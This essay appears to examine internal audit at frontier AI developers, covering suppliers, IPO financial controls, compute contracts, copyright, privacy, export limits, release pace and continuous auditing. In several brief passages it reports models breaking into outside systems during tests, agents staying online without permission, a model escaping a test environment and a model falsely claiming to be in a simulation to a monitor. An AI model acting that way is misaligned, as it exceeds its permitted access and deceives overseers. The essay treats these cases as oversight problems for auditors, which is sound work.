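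The provider may also be a shareholder. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, though Google also competes with it. Managers may hesitate to press an investor for better terms or to report its failings, so the auditors would check who negotiated the contract and whether the board saw other offers. A director with ties to the provider should not decide what happens to an audit finding about it. The accounting for these large commitments belongs in the financial audits.

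### The people who write and grade training data

Annotation is the work of writing, labelling and rating the examples a model learns from. In September 2026, Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, citing a 404 Media investigation, reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's answers. OpenAI hid users' names and tried to filter out other personal details, but acknowledged that some get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also has people review real conversations, but only from users who have turned on a setting that allows it. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about their privacy (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

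Mercor organised this work through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, so two companies stood between OpenAI and the people reading its users' messages. Mercor had suffered a serious breach that spring. An auditor would look for a record that OpenAI had checked Mercor's repairs before sending it users' conversations, or continuing to. The auditor would also trace a few reviewers through both companies to find out who vetted them. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors who used its models without filters, and later admitted that the vetting was weak.

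Working conditions belong in the same audit. One North American reviewer said the ChatGPT work paid more than $50 an hour, well above the usual rate for similar work, but one person's pay is weak evidence of conditions at other suppliers or in poorer countries. When Meta suspended its projects with Mercor, some contractors who had no part in the breach could not log hours and lost income. The auditors could compare what a sample of workers were paid with the hours they spent, including unpaid training and waiting, and ask whether workers can complain without losing assignments. This matters for safety too, because a worker who fears losing the next job is unlikely to report that the grading instructions make no sense.

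Poor conditions can also spoil the data. A worker paid by the task has a reason to hurry, or to let a chatbot write the answer. A doctor might reuse a real patient's notes, and a lawyer might reuse a client's contract. To check for this, the auditors would establish each example's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether the person who supplied it had the right to do so. They could draw 100 examples at random from a finished training set and try to trace each to a named person, a date and a signed agreement. If they can trace only 70, the company can't say where about 30% of its purchased data came from, and if one source turned out to be illegal or deliberately corrupted, it could not find everything that source had contributed.

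### Rating suppliers

**Worst credible harm** is very high for suppliers that store weights or run models with reduced safeguards. In Irregular's tests, models used ordinary hacking methods to break into real companies' systems, and a more capable model could do far more damage through the same open connection. The worst credible harm is high for data suppliers, which could leak training methods or corrupt a model, and moderate for a company like Mixpanel.

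A supplier's contract changes about once a year, but its subcontractors, staff and software can change every week. Hackers spread their code through LiteLLM within hours. The audit unit should update the ranking every quarter and examine the suppliers in the top two rows at least once a year.

Customers of cloud providers get partial assurance from outside auditors, but customers of testing and data companies have mostly had to rely on the suppliers' own claims. The audit unit should begin with the suppliers that run the company's models without safeguards, because a questionnaire about confidential data can miss them.

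## Going public: the financial and legal audits peculiar to OpenAI and Anthropic

Several of Anthropic's largest suppliers own shares in it, and the public has been able to buy shares since November 2026. A listing sets fixed legal deadlines for the financial audits but not for most of the safety audits, so a small unit can easily spend its time on the accounts first.

### Where the two listings stand

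Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 1 June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering closed the next day, after Anthropic (2026) and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026) reports gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies.

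OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) says OpenAI has pushed the listing to next year. Outsiders therefore know much less about its accounts than about Anthropic's. The newsletter capefearadvisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's audited 2025 statement became public only through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting.

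Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies can do without a majority of independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit unit but Nasdaq does not, so Anthropic's directors have to decide whether they want one.

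### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Two of its sections matter most here.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that the report contains no material untruth they know of, and that they have told the external auditors and the audit committee about serious control weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

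Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Under part (a), management assesses these controls once a year and publishes its conclusion. Under part (b), the external auditor gives its own opinion on them. Management can't call the controls effective if they have even one material weakness, which is a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught.

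New companies get time to prepare. Assuming that the SEC leaves its rules alone, Anthropic's timetable looks like this:

| Report | Due by | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2026 | 31 March 2027 | Section 302 certificates, without the statement on the design of financial controls; no section 404 report |
| Quarterly reports in 2027 | About six weeks after each quarter | The same certificates |
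| Annual report for 2027 | 29 February 2028 | Full certificates, management's assessment and the external auditor's opinion |

Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can put off the external opinion for up to five years. Anthropic had about $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, so it has to meet both parts of section 404 at once. OpenAI would be in the same position if it listed.

The assessment describes the controls as they stand on 31 December 2027. A monthly control has to run for several months before anyone can test it, so one repaired in November can't be tested by that date.

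### How this can absorb a small audit unit

Section 404 makes management responsible for assessing the company's controls over financial reporting. But internal auditors know how to test controls, and an external auditor may rely on some of their results, which can lower its fee. The finance department therefore has good reasons to borrow internal auditors.

The invented unit of five auditors completes about 17 engagements a year. If the company has 150 important financial controls and each needs 25 hours of testing, the testing would take 3,750 hours, more than half of the unit's time, and leave room for only about eight other engagements. Unlike the protection of model weights, the accounts would have a legal deadline and an outside firm checking them.

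The chief audit executive could ask the board to pay for a separate controls team in the finance department or for outside testers. The audit unit would then review a sample of their work. If the board refuses, the executive should at least show it which safety audits the decision displaces.

Under Section 302, executives also certify the company's procedures for getting all reportable information, not just financial information, to the people who write its reports. At an AI developer, that includes safety incidents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a prospectus with about 94 pages of risk factors, including test sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which models reached outside systems. Auditors could check whether the people drafting each quarter's report knew about every serious incident in that quarter's log before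 the executives signed.

Listed companies must also tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A theft of model weights could qualify, but a break-in by the company's own model at another company probably would not, because the rule concerns harm to the listed company's systems and data.

### Run rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned in a past period under accounting rules. Run rate is recent sales projected over a year. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's formula as usage fees from the last 28 days times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12.

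The gap between run rate and booked revenue can be wide when sales grow fast. An investor newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, puts the run rate at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice the revenue booked that year. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reports booked revenue of $17.0 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives a run rate of $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. These figures are consistent, but the $81 billion reflects sales in October, which the published accounts did not cover.

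The formula also magnifies one-off sales. A customer that spends $100 million on a single project in October adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if it buys nothing in November.

The external auditor's opinion on the accounts doesn't cover the run rate. An internal auditor can recalculate it from the raw billing records, compare billing for the 28 days with the revenue in the accounts for the same days, and ask about any difference. The most likely causes are refunds, free credits and unusually large orders. The auditor should also find out whether anyone's bonus depends on the figure.

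### Sales through cloud partners

Customers can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, which is gross reporting, or $80 of revenue, which is net. The profit is the same. US accounting rules call for gross reporting if the seller controls the service before the customer receives it, and for net reporting if it only arranges the sale for another seller. The signs of control include who sets the price and who is responsible if the service fails.

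Anthropic records the partners' fees as a sales and marketing cost. These fees rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Deducting that increase would lower revenue for the first half of 2026 from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion, a drop of about 17 percent. Weiss Ratings says that Anthropic's peers report revenue net of such fees, so a simple comparison would overstate Anthropic's relative revenue. That doesn't make Anthropic's method wrong, but the analyst firm Futurum Group, in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, had expected the SEC to look closely at the classification.

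To test it, auditors could sample ten large cloud customers, read the contracts for the signs of control, and match the partner's monthly statements to the revenue recorded. Because each sale also gives a customer access to the model, the auditors can use the same sample to check whether the misuse monitors cover that access and who could identify the customer behind a suspicious account.

### Compute commitments

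According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. NDTV Profit gives a later total of $900.9 billion for the commitments. Neither total includes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed amount, according to the National Law Review.

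The total mixes obligations of very different kinds. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
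| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $19 billion from January 2027 until the last contract ended in June, a small part of the headline amount. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed payments with customers who can leave at any time. Five of those customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* (Muppidi and Hirsch).

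The main risk for an auditor is a missing or misclassified contract. Anthropic left its table of obligations blank in its first confidential filing, five amendments and the public filing of 26 October, though the table's categories changed over that time. Auditors could build their own list from signed contracts, board approvals and large payments, trace each item to the table, and split each item into what the company must pay, what it can cancel and what depends on delivery.

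They would also test how the company divides its computing bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treated $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion first-half bill as the cost of serving customers and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Reclassifying $1 billion of research computing as serving customers would leave the loss unchanged but lower the share of revenue left after serving costs from 85 to 79 percent. Auditors can recalculate the split from the job logs. A training run mislabelled as serving customers would distort the accounts and could also be missing from the list of runs that the safety team watches.

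Fixed bills also put pressure on safety decisions. Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and it warns in its prospectus that pauses can delay revenue. Its commitments due within a year average $5.8 billion a month, which it owes even when a training run is on hold. The company can use the idle chips for something else, but the auditors should read the record of the decision to resume and check whether the security work was finished or the company resumed because of the cost.

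### Suppliers that invest and buy

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power, resell its models, buy them for internal use, and hold shares in the company. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Another $15 billion from Amazon becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit to pay the rent.

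These arrangements can be good business for both sides, but the prices are harder to trust. Suppose a supplier pays $1 billion for shares worth $900 million and sells the company $5 billion of computing. The extra $100 million may be a discount on the computing, in which case the accounts should show a lower computing cost. A supplier could also overpay for the company's products in return for a larger contract, which would make demand look stronger than it is.

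Different departments often handle different parts of such a deal, so auditors should collect everything signed with the same group of companies within, say, six months, including emails about side promises, and compare the prices with those of suppliers that hold no shares. Amazon can also recover some of its $6.2 billion in older loans to Anthropic by withholding money it owes Anthropic for other things. The auditors would check that Anthropic still records the full sale and reduces the loan by the amount withheld.

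Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, including $72.4 billion that came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The sum is very large and the notes are difficult to value, but the external auditor will already spend many hours on them, and an internal audit would add little to the specialists' work.

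### Copyright: what the company still holds

In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in a case brought by three authors that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. His ruling did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which would have come to $72 billion.

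Under this ruling, how the company obtained a file mattered more than how it used the file. The authors' lawyers and the court could examine what the lawsuit brought out, but only someone inside the company can search all its storage. Engineers usually convert books to plain text before training, and a search for the original files would miss those copies. The auditors could instead search every training set and backup for distinctive sentences from 50 of the listed books. For each match, they would ask for a purchase record, a licence or a lawyer's instruction to keep the copy as evidence.

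The provenance records that auditors check for purchased data could also help safety staff find and remove instructions for making a pathogen.

### Privacy: a fine that did not last

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about this use of their data, had not reported a March 2023 data breach to the authority, and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

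The annulment removed the penalty, but privacy still belongs in the audit plan, because a court judging a regulator's decision does not test whether a company's controls work today. An auditor could create a test account, hold a few conversations, ask for their deletion, and then look for them in the company's logs, its training data and its suppliers' copies. The auditor could also test the age checks with a second account whose user claims to be 12. That would test safety too, since a child may act on bad advice that an adult would ignore.

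Safety staff who investigate misuse prefer to keep conversations for a long time, while privacy law pushes a company to delete them early. Auditors can check that someone with authority has set a retention period for each kind of log, and that no entries are older than that.

### Export controls and access to models

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. If a developer has rented or leased chips abroad, auditors can check a sample of serial numbers against the recorded locations and licences.

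In 2026 the government applied the same kind of control to models. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline. A company that couldn't reliably tell permitted users from others would have had little choice but to do this. Government lawyers can judge whether a company obeyed such an order, but they won't see how close it came to breaking it. Auditors could run a drill in which the company limits a test model to an approved list of users and the auditors try to get around the limit through the public website, the programming interface, each cloud partner and the employees' own tools.

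The drill would help in a safety emergency, when a company might want to withdraw a dangerous ability from everyone except vetted researchers. Export law can require a company to know its employees' nationalities, but security checks should depend on what employees can access rather than on their nationality. The legal department should hold the nationality records and use them only for licences, and auditors can check whether anyone else has opened them.

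### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit, so its reorganisation in October 2025 came under the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charitable assets. Both let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, on conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board.

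The last condition fell due in late October 2026, and auditors can check it against a list of directors. The power to halt a release is harder to test, because a committee that learns of a launch too late can't use that power in practice. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, auditors would check when the committee received the safety evidence, whether it was the same evidence the company's leaders had, and how the committee would have stopped the launch the evening before.

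The attorneys general can demand answers, but they depend largely on what OpenAI tells them, whereas internal auditors can read the committee's calendar invitations, papers and related emails. But if the audit unit answers only to the company's board, it would send a finding about the committee to the directors whom the committee is meant to check. The unit's charter should therefore let the chief audit executive also report safety findings directly to the Foundation's committee.

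### Rating the financial and legal areas

The three ranking inputs differ too much across these areas for one rating, and so does the work that outsiders leave undone.

| Area | Worst credible harm | Speed of change | Assurance already in place | What only internal audit would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | High: large losses for investors | Quarterly | Strong: external auditor, SEC review | Pressure on staff before a deadline |
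| Run rate | High: the same | Monthly | Partial | Whether billing records support it |
| Compute and investor deals | Very high: insolvency | Months | Partial: external auditor tests the accounting | Side promises; the full list of contracts |
| Copyright | High: billions in damages | Weeks, as new data arrives | Partial: courts, after a lawsuit | What is still in storage |
| Privacy | High: exposure of intimate conversations | Weeks | Partial: regulators, after a complaint | Whether deletion works |
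| Export and access controls | Very high: a hostile state gains a dangerous model | Days, after a new order | Partial: lawyers and the Commerce Department | Whether a block holds on every route |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Very high: a release that nobody could halt | With every release | Partial: two attorneys general | What the committee knew, and when |

The published accounts have the strongest assurance of any item in the table and will probably attract the most requests for auditors' time. For 2027, an audit unit at Anthropic would do better to leave most routine control testing to others and begin with the contract list and the run rate. At OpenAI, which has no listing date, the unit should begin with the undertakings, because a company preparing to sell shares will soon have many new investors who want its models released on time.

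## Anthropic's five releases in sixteen weeks: auditing at the speed of development

A listed company knows the due dates of its financial reports a year ahead, but a developer releases a model when it is ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, as Ata (2026) reported in *Anthropic just released its most powerful AI model yet*. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The five release dates span 111 days and are about 28 days apart on average.

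The list of five releases omits Sonnet 5, which came out on 30 June according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Including it makes six release dates, about 22 days apart. Auditors using the shorter list would have skipped a model that Anthropic described as close to its larger Opus 4.8 in performance. They should compile the list from the systems that serve customers, not from news coverage.

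Anthropic has kept up this pace. It launched Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), and its *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under 9 November.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
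| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 9 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 33 |

Eight release dates in 153 days still average one about every 22 days, or roughly 17 a year. When Gomez and colleagues wrote about audit frequency in December 2025, they assumed a major release about every 110 days. Not all of Anthropic's releases are major, but small models can come with new controls. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that Haiku 5.5 was the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity requests.

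Auditors on an annual cycle who examined Fable 5 in June would not return until about 17 releases later. A rapid review, which gives limited assurance on a narrow question within six to eight weeks, is also too slow to keep up with individual models. Auditors who began one on Fable 5.1 on 1 September would have reported between 13 and 27 October, after three newer models had come out.

The auditors can keep up by auditing the release process once a year and checking only a short list of evidence for each model. They confirm that the evaluators tested the version customers will get, that the model was approved before release, and that staff met the conditions of the approval. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), so that release needed one set of capability results and two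 sets of safeguard results. At two working days each, 17 releases would take 272 hours, about 4 percent of the hypothetical five-person unit's time.

The pace of releases may slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a 30 November post by the head of Anthropic, sets out voluntary steps by the company. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. But Anthropic can still update its current models in the meantime.

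### How many items to examine

For work that people do thousands of times a year, auditors traditionally test a random sample. Suppose that 5 percent of changes lack approval. The chance that one randomly chosen change has approval is 0.95, and the chance that all *n* changes in a sample do is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditors want a sample so large that this would happen less than 5 percent of the time:

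0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

They therefore need 59 items. If all 59 have approval, the auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. A plan that tolerates one exception needs 93 items for the same conclusion.

A rate below 5 percent may be acceptable for expense claims, but a developer that makes 10,000 changes a month could still have almost 500 unapproved ones. At xAI, one change was enough to make Grok praise Hitler. Auditors need much larger samples to rule out lower rates.

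| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed, with no exceptions |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

If only one of the 10,000 changes is bad, a sample of 59 has a 0.6 percent chance of including it. The auditors therefore need a program that checks every change.

There are too few releases to sample, so the auditors can examine all eight and know exactly what happened in each. Eight clean releases would still be weak evidence about the next one, because by the same formula they are consistent with a process that fails up to 31 percent of the time. The auditors should therefore also test the process directly, for example by trying to push an unapproved model through a test copy of the release software.

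### More changes and fewer human reviewers

Developers change the products around their models between model releases. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its Claude apps list new features on seven dates in November 2026. On 20 November, Anthropic began offering business customers a feature that lets Claude see a user's screen and work in desktop programs. Users of the desktop app can also choose to receive a new version about once a day.

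AI tools also increase how much code staff write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Output was also rising for other reasons, so the study's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase.

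For an auditor, the effect on reviewing matters more than the productivity gain. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on 21 percent of changes, down from 39 percent, and approved about half without comment throughout the period.

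Almost a third of changes would therefore have violated a policy requiring a second person's approval, and reviewers may have barely read many of the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects and outages. They studied one company that was not a frontier developer and was unusually well equipped with AI tools, so the increase elsewhere may be smaller.

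Unreviewed work may also cluster among a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans reviewed less than 30 percent of the code from developers who run fleets of AI agents, compared with about 80 percent of code written without AI. Other AI-written code was reviewed less often than human code overall, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Auditors should therefore examine the heaviest users of agents separately, because a random sample of staff could miss them.

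### Continuous auditing, with one rule

Suppose the rule is that no model may serve customers without a matching approval record. An audit unit could automate it as follows:

1. The auditors agree on definitions with the owner of the release process. "Serving customers" includes a trial on 1 percent of traffic. "Matching" means that the approval names the same weights and safeguards and is older than the first customer request.
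2. They choose two sources kept by different teams, namely the logs of the computers that answer customers and the register of approvals. The release team's own list won't do, because it would omit any model that went around the team.
3. Every hour, a program compares the two, using the fingerprint of each model's weights and settings.
4. An auditor investigates each mismatch, beginning with the exceptions log. If a live model has no approval, the auditor tells the incident team at once.
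5. The auditors record each cause and how long the mismatch lasted. Every quarter, they give the board the totals, including how many models the program checked.

In a hypothetical run, the program finds 46 versions in use and matches 43 of them. One mismatch comes from a typing error in the register. Another is an old version that engineers restored during a rollback, after its approval had expired. The third is an unapproved version on trial with 0.5 percent of customers.

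The same method would suit one of Anthropic's newest commitments. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models, except for alignment, security and safety work. Two weeks is too short for a scheduled audit to catch a breach in time, but a program could list every job that used the new model during the wait. People would still have to read a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work.

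Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the wait or the delay to pretraining, because Anthropic holds all the dates and decides which work is exempt. The objection is fair. Internal auditors could check both by comparing the October training schedule with the computing logs, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

Managers also run programs that watch for unapproved models, and these may look the same as the auditors' program. Management's program is a control that can block a release, and managers have to fix whatever it finds. The auditors' program only reads data, to show the board whether the control works. If management already has a good monitor, the auditors can use its reports, as the IIA's guide suggests. They should still occasionally plant a harmless unapproved model to see whether the monitor detects it and how quickly staff react.

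### Agile auditing

Some questions need interviews and judgement, which a program can't supply. Agile auditing speeds up this work by borrowing the software practice of working in short cycles instead of planning a whole project at the start. The auditors split an engagement into questions and rank them in a list called a backlog. They spend about two weeks on the top question, report what they found, and rerank the rest.

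For an audit of releases, the backlog might start like this:

1. Can anyone release a model without approval?
2. Did the evaluators test the version that customers received?
3. Did staff meet the conditions attached to each approval?
4. Are the minutes complete?

If auditors find in the first two weeks that an engineer can bypass approval, the company can fix that before the next launch instead of learning about it in a report three months later. If a new model comes out during the audit, auditors can move its conditions to the top of the list.

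The method has drawbacks. The auditors may never answer low-ranked questions, and they must tell the board which ones they dropped. Early findings can turn out to be wrong, so the auditors need to label them provisional. Managers also have to make time for the auditors every two weeks.

Little has been published about experience with these methods. Accounts of agile auditing come mostly from consultants who sell it and audit units describing their own projects, and they seldom compare its results with those of ordinary audits. Gomez and colleagues call continuous auditing the least mature of their options and cite research showing that audit teams often lack the digital skills for it. They also point to a rapid review that the Global Fund, an international health financier, used in 2025 to examine cuts to its country allocations. None of this shows that the methods work at an AI developer.

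### What can go wrong

False alarms can overwhelm the auditors. Suppose that 10 of a month's 10,000 changes are unapproved, and the program flags all of them plus 1 percent of the approved ones. The auditors get about 110 alarms, of which 10 are real. At 20 minutes each, that takes 37 hours. If the program flags 10 percent of the approved changes instead, they get about 1,000 alarms and need more than 330 hours, so they will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them.

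Automated rules raise many false alarms when records are poor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of AI-written pull requests in popular software projects, though it cautions that people may have inspected some of them without recording it. A rule that flagged every missing review would have raised more than 20,000 alarms in those projects. It is better to start with rules that need an exact match, such as the one for live models, and to make the software record every review before automating a rule about reviews.

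**The auditors can end up operating the control.** If managers rely on the audit program to find unapproved models, it becomes the company's main safeguard, and nobody independent is left to test it. Once a rule runs reliably, the auditors should hand it to management and keep a separate, less frequent test. Their evidence check before each release carries the same risk, so they should report missing documents but not approve the release.

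The program that auditors use to check models also needs checking. Gomez and colleagues cite the worry that this could go on forever, since any tool that checks the program would need checking too. The auditors can stop the regress with simple tests, such as planting a fault every week and seeing whether the program finds it. They can also look at how many models the program checked, because a program that has lost its data feed reports zero exceptions, just like one that checked every model and found no problems.

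**AI tools can do some audit work**, such as finding the passage in a 200-page file that addresses a condition, because a person can then read that passage. Matching a model to its approval doesn't require AI. Having AI tools judge whether a file meets a condition is riskier, because a developer would probably use its own model, which may share the blind spots of the models under audit. One of Anthropic's monitors, for example, would have accepted a model's false claim to be in a simulation. If an AI tool clears 10,000 files, the auditors should read a random 299 of them. Even if all 299 are correct, the tool could still have wrongly cleared almost 100 of the 10,000.

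### Choosing a frequency

Gomez and colleagues compare four ways to time audits and suggest which areas suit each. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Frequency | Suitable areas | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable systems | Findings may be out of date within months | How leaders approve releases |
| Quarterly or twice a year | Model-level controls and fast-changing systems, especially after a serious incident | Heavy demands on the teams under audit | Isolation of test environments after a model has escaped |
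| Rapid review in 6 to 8 weeks | An unexpected problem in any area | Limited assurance, and planned work has to wait | A new type of jailbreak |
| Continuous | System controls and some technical signals from models | Engineering costs, scarce skills and more sensitive data to protect | Matching live models to approvals |

The paper notes that formal audits more than once a year are rare even in high-risk industries, because each takes weeks of work from both sides. It schedules governance audits annually because it assumes governance changes slowly. But Anthropic's safety policy had five versions in four and a half months, so the auditors should also check each new version as it appears.

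The audit plan needs updating more often than most audits need repeating, but updating it mainly takes the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates the minimum for a frontier developer. They cite Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks that used its models. In August 2025 people were still closely directing the attacks, but in November the company disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A plan written that summer would have understated the risk by winter.

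With a release every 22 days, a quarterly update would come after about four new models. The chief audit executive could instead review the ratings briefly after each release and ask the board to approve a revision only when a rating changes.

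## The areas compared: an illustrative first-year audit plan

A chief audit executive who reviews the risk ratings after every release must first have an approved plan to revise. The plan has to divide a few people's time among areas that look very different but have similar failures.

In several cases, people accepted a statement when evidence was available. Google left Linwei Ding's network access in place after he signed a declaration that he had deleted its files. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a simple test would have shown that they did.

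Companies also relied on controls that nobody had tried hard to defeat. Google's monitoring software missed files that Ding had altered. xAI reviewed edits to Grok's prompt but left the review open to bypass through the code that assembles the prompt. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after repairs on 7 July 2026, and its agents were online again just after midnight.

Bad news spread slowly at both OpenAI and Texas City. OpenAI staff saw agents online without permission 55 days before the company contained them. At Texas City, three audit teams had reported late equipment inspections before the explosion.

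Auditors can therefore use much the same approach in every area. They ask for the evidence behind an approval, try to bypass the control, and measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

### How the areas differ

Some areas have clear criteria and others have almost none. An auditor can check whether everyone who can read the model weights has an approval on file. But an auditor who asked whether OpenAI had enough alignment evidence to restart its largest training run in August would have had no published standard to apply.

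Audit findings also go out of date at different rates. A list of computing contracts stays useful for months, while a system prompt can change the same afternoon it is audited. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko sees the same problem for outside auditors, because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The law requires an outside firm to check a listed company's accounts, whereas most outside safety checks happen on the developer's terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the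 developers they assess. An internal auditor can talk to employees in private, which outside assessors cannot always do. At OpenAI, employees who are not on an approved list can approach Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

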